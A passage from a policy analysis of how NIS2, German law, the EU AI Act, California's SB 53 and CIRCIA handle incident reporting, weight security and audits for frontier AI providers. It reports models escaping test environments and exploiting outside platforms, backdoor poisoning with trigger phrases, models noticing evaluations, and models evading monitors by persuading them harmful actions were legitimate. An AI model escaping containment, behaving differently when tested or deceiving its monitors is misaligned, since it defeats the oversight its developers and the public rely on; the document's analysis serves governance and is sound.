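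The case has changed the politics of the law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The legislature has not yet enacted these recommendations.

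### A released model that gives dangerous help

The hardest case is when a researcher discovers that a model already on sale gives useful help with a serious attack, despite the developer's safeguards. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it for that purpose. The servers are working, and no one has stolen or altered anything.

In cybersecurity, integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without permission. The failure of the safeguards doesn't compromise the service's integrity in this sense, because the model produces what its weights and instructions lead it to produce. Calling this a loss of integrity would turn any unwanted answer into a possible incident. The criterion for incidents that could cause a death doesn't make the failure reportable either, because it too applies only once there is an incident.

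NIS2 has a broader term, "cyber threat", for circumstances that could damage computer systems or harm their users. An AI model's help with hacking might qualify, and the provider could report it voluntarily. If the threat was significant and could affect the provider's customers, the provider would also have to tell them how to protect themselves. Help with a biological weapon would not qualify, because it doesn't threaten computer systems.

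The AI Act, the code of practice and California's law don't require an incident report for this discovery either, unless it leads to harm. The closest requirement is in the code, under which signatories must update the risk report they give the AI Office if they have reason to believe that its conclusions no longer hold.

Stretching the word "incident" this far would be a mistake, because a response team that knows how to remove an intruder from a network can't do much about a model's knowledge of chemistry. Medicines law has a better solution, a separate reporting duty for dangerous products. Drug companies in the EU must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days, even if nothing went wrong at the factory. An equivalent AI rule could require developers to tell the AI Office when a released model exceeds a danger level they set themselves, or when someone finds a reliable way around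 its safeguards for the most dangerous requests. The threshold would need to be high, because users constantly find small ways around safeguards.

### Evidence that reporting works

Infrastructure operators do use the system. The BSI received 726 reports from KRITIS operators in the year to June 2024, up from 490 the year before, according to its annual situation reports. The increase could be due to more attacks, more technical failures or greater willingness to report. The totals don't include unreported incidents or measure how often a report led to a warning that protected someone else.

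Germany's wider reporting duty under NIS2 took effect only in December 2025, and no total for its first year has been found. The directive should eventually produce better evidence. Every three months, member states must send ENISA anonymised summaries of incidents, threats and near misses, and ENISA must share its findings with them every six months.

Under-reporting is inherently hard to measure, but one known cause is a badly chosen trigger for reporting. Britain's 2018 rules for essential services require a report only if an incident has significantly affected the continuity of the service, so an operator need not report an intruder who copies plans and waits. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the duty to incidents capable of having a significant effect. California's rule on stolen weights has a similar weakness because it applies only after harm has occurred.

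Frontier AI companies disclose some incidents voluntarily. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face case in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED adds that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others doesn't prove that their models never escaped. When disclosure is voluntary, the most open companies can look the most dangerous, which gives the others a reason to keep quiet. Requiring all developers to report incidents would remove that disadvantage.

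California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the state has published no figures on the reports it has received. It must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The public can't request the individual reports because the Legislature exempted them from the state's public records act. The law covers only a few companies and defines reportable incidents narrowly, so the first summary could be very short. That would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong, because the Hugging Face case did not have to be reported.

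*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and it treats how incoming reports are sorted as an important design choice. Sorting matters more when the trigger for reporting is wider, because officials must be able to tell an escaped model from a trivial fault.

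### CIRCIA's unfinished definitions

The United States has spent more than four years trying to settle these questions for infrastructure operators. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to define who must report and what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

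The proposed rule would cover any company in the 16 infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants at CISA's public meetings in June wanted the agency to drop the size test, but CISA did not commit to doing so. It is also unclear whether the rule will apply to foreign companies. The rule could cover a large frontier AI provider if CISA treats it as part of the information technology sector.

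An incident would be reportable if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affected safety, or significantly disrupted operations. A serious compromise through a supplier would also be reportable. Theft of model weights or a long outage would probably meet this definition, but a dangerous answer from a working model would not.

A covered company would have to report even if the affected system had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Participants told CISA that this would overwhelm it with low-value reports. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records that companies had already raised this objection in writing. Participants also worried about collecting details of companies' unrepaired weaknesses in one place, where an attacker might find them. This concern is even stronger for AI, because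 a detailed report on how to get dangerous help from a model could be dangerous. The first report should therefore describe the type and severity of the problem and leave the exact method for a more secure channel.

### Reporting the same event several times

A theft of weights and customer conversations could require three reports in the EU. The provider would have 24 hours to warn its national response team, 72 hours to notify a data protection authority and, if it had signed the code of practice, five days to tell the AI Office. If the attack also affected the security of software the provider sells, the Cyber Resilience Act could require a further report. Since 11 September 2026, those reports have gone through a separate EU platform, according to a table by Taylor Wessing. Companies object to filling in several forms about one event while they are still trying to contain it.

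The European Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing a single reporting point as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Companies would submit reports to a portal run by ENISA, which would forward them to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws the portal would serve: NIS2, the CER Directive, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, the general data protection law and the law on electronic identification. The AI Act is not among them, so a frontier AI provider would still have to report separately to the AI Office.

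The portal would also not change what triggers a NIS2 report, what the report must contain or when it is due, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Companies would no longer have to work out where to send each report, but they would still have to decide whether each law applied. Adding AI Act reports to the portal would be worthwhile, because the AI Office and the national response teams would then learn of stolen weights at the same time.

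The proposal for a single EU reporting point has support, but its details are still under negotiation. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper on it, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026). That month, Germany told the other governments that it had not finished assessing the proposal (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)*, 2026). By 7 May, negotiators had provisionally agreed on a separate part of the package that amends the AI Act, but Parliament was still working on the other proposals (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). There is no sign that the EU has adopted the single reporting point since then.

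To reduce duplicate reporting in the US, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. CISA's proposal did not identify any existing rule that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). California's law similarly lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule for AI, but Congress has not yet passed one.

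## Minimum security requirements

A security baseline is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, because by the time a provider reports a theft, the thief already has the weights. Article 21(2) of the European Union's NIS2 directive lists ten security measures, which are the same for a dairy as for a cloud company.

| Measure | What it would mean for a frontier AI provider | AI-specific content needed |
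|---|---|---|
| (a) Risk analysis and security policies | Work out who might attack the weights, the training data and customers' conversations | Yes |
| (b) Incident handling | Find intruders, remove them and keep records | Little |
| (c) Backups, recovery and crisis management | Restore the service after a failure | Little |
| (d) Supply chain security | Check cloud hosts, chip suppliers and sellers of training data | Some |
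| (e) Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | Repair weaknesses in software and check training data for tampering | Yes |
| (f) Checks on whether the measures work | Hire testers to try to steal the weights | Some |
| (g) Basic cyber hygiene and training | Teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails | No |
| (h) Cryptography | Encrypt the weights, if possible even while they are in use | Yes |
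| (i) Personnel security, access control and asset management | Vet staff, limit who can reach the weights and record every copy | Yes |
| (j) Multi-factor login and secure communications | Require a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key | No |

### How strict the measures must be

NIS2 requires companies to reach a level of protection "appropriate to the risks posed" rather than a fixed level. They must take into account the state of the art, relevant standards and the cost. Whether a measure is proportionate also depends on the company's size and exposure to risk, and on how likely and how severe an incident would be, including its effect on society and the economy. This societal and economic effect matters for AI because the harm a thief could do with a model's weights may far exceed the cost of training it.

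The German version is slightly stricter. Section 30 of the BSI Act, as drafted in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), copies the ten measures and adds that they should comply with the state of the art (*Stand der Technik*). In German law, this means advanced methods that are proven in practice. A company can't defend poor security by showing that its competitors' security is also poor, but it doesn't have to develop new methods.

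The 2024 European Commission regulation that defines reportable incidents for cloud companies also spells out the ten measures for them in more detail, and German law gives it priority over the national list. It requires companies to classify their data and equipment by the protection each needs, divide their networks into separate zones and check the backgrounds of staff in sensitive roles. It has no rule specific to model weights.

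### What Germany adds for critical installations

Section 31 imposes two further requirements on operators of critical installations. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025) left both sections as the government had drafted them.

One requirement is that operators run attack detection systems, which continuously and automatically collect and evaluate operational data so that operators can spot threats and respond to disruptions. This duty is older than NIS2 and, according to Hunsänger (2025), has applied to infrastructure operators since 1 May 2023.

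Attack detection would suit a model provider well because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the provider limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying the file takes about 22 hours, and at 10 megabits it takes more than nine days. A system that detects unusual traffic within an hour or two would catch the theft when only a fraction of the file had been copied.

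The other requirement raises the general standard. Stricter measures count as proportionate unless the effort is out of proportion to the consequences of the installation failing or being impaired. This test concerns disruption to supply, so it gives the BSI no clear reason to demand stronger protection against the copying of model weights. Section 31 also covers only the systems the installation needs to work, so an unreleased model on a research network would fall outside it.

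### Standards written by the industry

German law lets companies help define the state of the art for them. Particularly important entities and their associations can propose an industry-specific security standard, known as a B3S. The BSI decides whether the standard is suitable, in agreement with the BBK and the federal authority that supervises the sector, and charges no fee. The proposed standard must not contradict or fall below the Commission's rules. Operators of critical installations can also propose standards that cover their extra duties.

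Working groups in a partnership between the state and infrastructure operators write most of these standards, according to the BSI's *FAQ on preparing an industry-specific security standard (B3S)*. A standard can set out a method instead of naming particular products or precautions. The BSI usually confirms a standard's suitability for three years. After that, the standard doesn't lapse automatically, but auditors can rely on it only to a limited extent. Operators don't have to use a standard, but doing so gives them legal certainty about what the BSI accepts as the state of the art, according to its *Industry-specific security standards*.

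AI providers could use this procedure to write rules for protecting weights, and they have enough in common for shared rules to be worthwhile. But three years between reviews is a long time in this industry. If the BSI had approved an AI standard in December 2023, its first review would be due only now. A German standard would also have limited reach, since a cloud provider with its main establishment in Ireland follows Irish law.

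### Measures that carry over

Frontier AI providers need the same basic protections as water utilities, because a stolen password is as dangerous at either. These protections are multi-factor authentication, tested backups, up-to-date software and vetted suppliers, and none of them requires a new law.

However, monthly security updates, which were respectable in 2024, may now be too slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, whereas models a year earlier found at most dozens, and that it can write attacks faster than companies usually install patches. The state-of-the-art standard handles this change well because the duty becomes stricter as practice improves, without amendments to the text.

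### Measures that need AI-specific content

**Weights** are hard to protect because the company has to use them. It can encrypt a backup and lock away the key, but to serve customers it must decrypt the weights in the memory of many chips at once. Newer chips can keep the decrypted data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Attackers may still get around the encryption. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes attacks that infer the keys from a data centre's sound or power fluctuations.

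Insiders can steal AI secrets without breaking in. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. Ding had copied material about chips and software into a notes application on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Model weights are far too large to steal this way, but an engineer who maintains the servers could weaken the controls for someone else. NIS2 requires personnel security and access control but doesn't specify whether one employee may access the weights alone. A useful AI rule would require two employees to take part whenever the weights are accessed.

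An attacker can create **poisoned training data** by planting material that trains the model to misbehave. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Ordinary integrity controls look for unauthorised changes, but a poisoner may publish the documents on a website and wait for the developer's software to collect them, which involves no unauthorised change. The developer therefore has to check where its data comes from and test the finished model for hidden behaviour.

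Distillation copies a model's abilities from its answers, without taking the weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy business customer could easily reach. In April, a White House memorandum cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation described "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. Each request looks like normal use, so access control alone doesn't help much. The provider also has to verify its customers and look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

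### What the model itself may do

A provider could take all ten measures NIS2 requires and still sell a model that helps customers plan attacks. The directive protects computer systems and the services that run on them. It has no rule on which requests a model must refuse, which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, or when a model is too dangerous to release.

The baseline is somewhat relevant to models that act inside the developer's own network. If the company gives an AI agent its own account with few rights, access control limits what the agent can reach. Separate network zones also make it harder for a model under test to get out. These controls might have made it harder for OpenAI's models to reach Hugging Face. But Article 21 doesn't specify which models need such containment or how strong it must be, which is a matter for AI law.

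### RAND's five security levels

The ten measures describe kinds of protection without specifying an attacker. RAND, an American research institute, sets out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level instead describes an attacker that the defences should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
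| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 professionals, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 professionals, several years | Up to $1 billion |

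RAND found 38 distinct ways to steal model weights. It judged that no company could reach security level 5 with the technology of the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. This is becoming less true, as the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network show. If a model supplies the skill, someone with a level 2 budget may be able to attempt attacks that used to require a criminal group. Defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if they have not changed.

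Companies' own statements put them around the middle of the scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new protections should stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. The protections included a limit on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and most state-backed attackers, so this is roughly level 3, with a gap for sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its most valuable technology to offline computers and was blocking outgoing connections unless staff approved them. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection up to level 4 for models able to automate AI research, but this is a target for future models.

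Outsiders are more pessimistic. In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to sabotage and model theft. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and notes that OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at details of its model designs. In August 2026, after the companies had had time to improve, Americans for Responsible Innovation still judged that private companies lacked the resources to secure their technology against hostile states.

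### Security in the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The code of practice sets out how signatories promise to meet that requirement, and it is much closer to RAND's approach than NIS2 is.

Each signatory must define a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders not backed by a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft cited RAND's level 3. The final text dropped the reference but sets a similar minimum.

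The code lists measures that fill many gaps in Article 21. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, limit the number of people and programs with access, and run background checks on those people. They also check training data for signs of tampering and guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. Signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same objectives.

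The commitment sensibly exempts a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

Companies that serve European customers could satisfy much of NIS2 by applying the code's measures to their cloud business, though complying with NIS2 would not satisfy much of the code. The code's main weakness is that signatories set their own security goal. A signatory that decides it need not expect a state attacker has promised roughly level 3 protection, and the AI Office would have to dispute that decision to get more.

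### What happens if a state steals the weights

A company that complies with NIS2 can still have its model weights stolen. For example, a foreign intelligence service might know of a flaw in the chips' firmware that no one else has discovered. It could use the flaw to enter the network, wait until it understood the traffic and copy the weights slowly enough to escape notice, even if the company had trained its staff, installed every available update and monitored its systems.

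Under section 65 of the BSI Act, as the Bundestag adopted it, a company commits an offence if it intentionally or negligently fails to take a required measure, or takes it incorrectly, incompletely or late, or if it doesn't document its compliance properly. Failing to report the theft would be a separate offence, but the loss alone would not be one. The authority would therefore ask whether the company had analysed the risk honestly and whether better protection was available at a reasonable cost.

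The company's own documents could be the best evidence against it. If the company concluded in its risk analysis that a state would probably try to steal the weights, but bought protection only against criminals, it would have to explain why. It could answer that no proven defence against a state attacker exists. That answer is strong for a level 5 attack but weaker for level 4, where known measures such as isolated networks would at least make the theft much harder.

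NIS2 requires member states to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The damage, the degree of negligence and the company's efforts to limit the harm affect the amount. German law also makes managers liable, but only to their own company, for damage caused by culpably neglecting their security duties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of turnover for breaches of its obligations, including inadequate security.

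Nuclear law is much stricter than NIS2 about hazards that nobody can yet control. The German Atomic Energy Act measures precautions by the state of science as well as technology. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar fast breeder reactor that the authority must therefore refuse a licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. NIS2 lets a company keep using an asset that it can't fully protect. This is clearly right for a hospital, since closing it would harm the patients the law is supposed to help, but it needs a better justification than NIS2 offers when the asset is model weights that could do great harm in the wrong hands.

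### A general baseline or detailed standards

The main dispute is whether a baseline written for tens of thousands of companies is strong enough for an asset that states want to steal. CSIS argues that it is too weak and calls for classifying frontier AI as critical infrastructure because of persistent state-backed attacks. But the benefits it expects are mainly shared intelligence and faster help after an incident, which don't fully address that weakness. Some doubt that the German baseline is adequate even for ordinary companies. The BSI's *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages am 13.10.2025* (2025) welcomed the bill as a clear improvement but judged that it did not yet fully match the threat.

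Opponents fear that binding technical standards would become outdated too quickly. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI changes so fast that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay leaves society exposed. They favour California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and officials verify them. NIS2 offers some support for this view. The EU adopted it two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, and its ten measures are still usable because they are so general, whereas a detailed list from 2022 would probably not have mentioned distillation.

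However, general wording can leave operators unsure what they must do. In August 2026, almost nine months after the German law took effect, the IT security association TeleTrusT (2026) was still asking the BSI what the measures required. It asked, for example, whether especially sensitive systems need extra technical isolation or whether it is enough to check users before letting them connect. A model provider needs to know this before it designs the network that holds its weights.

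The best approach is probably for the law to specify the kind of attacker companies must defend against and let them choose how. A rule could require companies to protect any model above a certain danger level against a level 4 attack, and an authority could update the description of that attacker every year. Companies could then change their controls as technology changed, but they couldn't choose to prepare only for a weaker attacker. The rule would work only if testers could imitate such an attacker convincingly, which would be difficult.

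Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a route to binding standards for AI data centres in the United States. CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would publish updated guidance with security baselines. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the centres' physical, cyber and personnel security and then develop enforceable standards with the companies. The defence research agency DARPA would fund security technology that is still missing. Auditing the centres first should make the standards more practical. But the proposal doesn't specify the attacker that the baselines should stop, and companies that help write the standards have a reason to prefer an attacker they can already stop.

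### What the baseline costs

The German government estimates that NIS2 will cost German businesses about €2.3 billion a year, plus a one-time €2.2 billion. The yearly cost would average about €77,000 for each of the 29,850 companies that the government expected the new rules to cover. Germany previously regulated only about 4,500 organisations, according to Reed Smith's *Germany’s NIS-2 Implementation Law enters into force*.

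Against this, the government sets €3.6 billion a year in prevented damage, which it calculates as follows:

1. Cyberattacks cost German companies an average of €210.7 billion a year, according to Bitkom's surveys.
2. Divided among 444,055 companies with at least ten employees, that is about €474,000 each, which the government rounds up to €500,000.
3. If the measures prevent half of the damage, each company saves €250,000.
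4. For 14,500 companies, the savings come to about €3.6 billion.

The third step is an assumption not based on any measurement. If the measures prevented only a quarter of the damage, the savings would be €1.8 billion and would no longer cover the yearly cost. But the calculation counts only companies' own losses. The government acknowledges that it can't put a price on, for example, a hospital turning away emergency patients. Harm to others is the main reason to regulate frontier AI providers, so the official estimate leaves out the most important benefit.

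The ordinary baseline would be a trivial expense for Google or OpenAI. Protection at level 4 or 5 would cost far more and would also slow research, because researchers on isolated networks can't move code and data freely. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors, and the public might gain little if thieves could steal an equally capable model from one of them. Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar point about security measures that only some developers adopt. A binding rule would place the burden on every company it covered, but developers it didn't cover would keep their advantage.

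## Audits and supervision

A company can write a good security policy and still leave a server open to the internet. Outside auditors may find the gap before an attacker does. Laws differ on who carries out the audit, how often, and what it covers.

### Inspections under NIS2

Under Article 32 of NIS2, officials can visit an essential entity, run random checks, scan its systems for known weaknesses, demand documents and order an audit. Under Article 33, they can use most of these powers on important entities too, but only after a sign of non-compliance, such as a tip-off or a badly handled incident. The company normally pays when the authority orders an audit by an independent body.

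Of the 29,850 companies the German government expected NIS2 to cover, it classed about 8,250 as particularly important and 21,600 as important. Those classed as important, nearly three quarters of the total, would not be inspected until there was some sign of a breach. If a large model provider were in this group, an authority might have no grounds to examine how it protects its weights until someone had tried to steal them.

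An authority that finds a breach can issue warnings and binding instructions, set a deadline for fixing the breach, and make the company publish what it did wrong. It can also appoint an officer to monitor an essential entity for a fixed period.

### What a German audit examines

Under section 39 of the BSI Act, only operators of critical installations must regularly prove compliance, and they must do so every three years. The previous law required proof every two years. The authorities choose the date of the first proof, which is at least three years after the operator comes under the rules. A model provider whose servers became critical in April 2028 might therefore not have to prove compliance until April 2031.

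The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator describes the systems its critical service needs, with a plan of the network.
2. It hires an auditor with experience of security, auditing and the sector.
3. The auditor reads the security policies, interviews staff, inspects the site and tests a sample of the measures.
4. The operator sends the BSI the results, including the defects found and a plan for repairing them.

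The BSI can ask for the full documentation and order repairs. The auditor also rates the operator's security management and emergency planning on a maturity scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 a system is only planned, and at level 3 the operator has set it up and documented it. The operator doesn't have to check regularly that it works until level 4. An operator can therefore reach level 3 with a fully documented alarm that would miss a real intruder.

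Much of this procedure would work at an AI company. An auditor could take the list of people with access to the model weights, pick twenty names and ask why each person needs access. The auditor could also try to copy a large dummy file out of the network and measure how long the security team takes to notice. But an audit limited to the critical installation could leave out the research network, where the newest model is.

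### Fines and managers' duties

The table gives the largest fine each law allows for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

| Law | Who enforces it | Routine checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, essential entity | National authority | At any time | At least €200 million |
| NIS2, important entity | National authority | None without signs of a breach | At least €140 million |
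| EU AI Act | AI Office | Requests for information | €300 million |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | None | $1 million per violation |

NIS2 sets maximum fines of 2% and 1.4% of turnover, but member states may set higher limits. German law has a separate maximum of €500,000 for failing to register, which is a serious sum for a medium-sized engineering firm but trivial for a frontier AI provider.

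NIS2 also requires managers personally to approve and oversee security measures and to attend training, which the German government expects at least every three years. If an essential entity ignores an authority's orders, a member state's authorities or courts can temporarily ban its chief executive from managing it. If an Irish subsidiary provides an AI company's European service, the ban would apply to the subsidiary's managers and could leave out the executives at the American parent who decide how to protect the model weights. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law contains a comparable ban.

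### How well the system works so far

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law. In May 2025, the European Commission sent final warnings to 19 of the 27 for not having fully done so. The 19 included Germany and Ireland, the latter a likely home state for American AI companies. Germany's law took effect almost 14 months late. Schmidt notes that Germany was also late with the CER Directive, which led to infringement proceedings. The Greek newspaper To Vima, citing Politico, reported that France and Spain had still not passed their NIS2 laws.

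German companies that the law covered from the start had until 6 March 2026 to register. By 1 July, 19,058 had registered, which was 64% of the government's estimate, so at most 64% of the estimated total met the deadline. Because the estimate is uncertain, nobody can tell how many of the missing 10,800 companies are breaking the law and how many aren't covered by it.

Part of the difficulty is that companies can't easily tell whether the new cybersecurity rules cover them. To Vima gives large ice cream makers, gum wholesalers and manufacturers of Christmas tree lights as examples. A Belgian member of the European Parliament complained that big schools with solar panels formally count as electricity producers. German landlords who pass on cable or internet service to tenants may count as telecoms providers. Andreas Daum, a lawyer at Noerr, says no court or regulator has settled whether the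 rules apply to them. The Commission replies that the law generally exempts small businesses and places lighter duties on less critical organisations.

A model provider is in much the same position as the landlords in these cases. An authority that supervises thousands of other companies may take years to contradict the provider's reading of the law. A law that named the handful of frontier AI providers, or listed their service as a category, would avoid this problem.

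### Official checks on frontier AI providers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It normally starts by asking for documents and information. If these don't show whether the provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by alerting the office. The provider must give access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and may have to share the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider that refuses access.

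The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act go further than an inspection under NIS2 because they cover what a model can do as well as how the company protects it. But the Act lets the office investigate without setting a date by which it must have examined each provider. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

American states check developers less. California requires developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have introduced yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing it. New York's amended law sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI companies.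 Without a stronger system, officials must rely mostly on what the companies tell them.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess the companies against them.

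The wording also lets companies choose from very different services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could probably satisfy that by hiring an accounting firm to check its access controls, or a research group to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

### Auditing an organisation and auditing a model

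An auditor of an organisation checks whether people and machines do what a rule requires. If the rule requires two approvals before anyone accesses the model weights, the auditor can search the log for entries with only one. The log might be false or the sample too small, but everyone agrees on what counts as compliance.

No comparable rule exists for a model's behaviour. Testers can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice or tries to deceive them, but nobody knows how a low rate in a test translates into behaviour during a year of real work. Unlike a water pump, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and accepts that models may notice evaluations more often than it believes. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had raised the same concern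 about Anthropic's alignment tests in an earlier review.

Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did well enough that the results couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate several weeks of frontier research reliably, but had to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

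Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of a model are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should therefore spend their time producing new evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's statements one by one.

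### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its August report that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely or would do little harm. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

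Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work "relatively lightweight". They had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, but no wider access to the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or deleted any part of it, but it deleted nothing. After hearing from the company, the researchers reworded some passages and improved the method of an experiment, but kept all their conclusions.

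Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A fuller account by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article, gives their main reasons:

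- Anthropic's test of covert abilities was a poor substitute for testing whether a model could evade the company's own monitoring. It missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models have since used in real incidents.
- Some incidents matched a type of misalignment that the report had treated as unlikely, one that appears only in particular situations. This weakened the whole argument that such cases were improbable.
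- The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the researchers thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and that the monitoring was weaker, than the public evidence suggested.

They asked Anthropic to publish four of the deleted items. They also recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end to find its gaps, and adding the risk, which Anthropic had left out, that a model might corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

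The agreement that risk is low won't last long if it depends on models being weak. The review appeared 14 weeks after the date it assessed, and a more capable model could invalidate its main reason for reassurance. A three-year audit cycle like Germany's would be too slow to catch such changes, and even a yearly one might miss several generations of models.

The headline that METR agreed with Anthropic leaves out most of what the review found, and the same was true of METR's review in May. In that earlier review, which covered Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's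 release.

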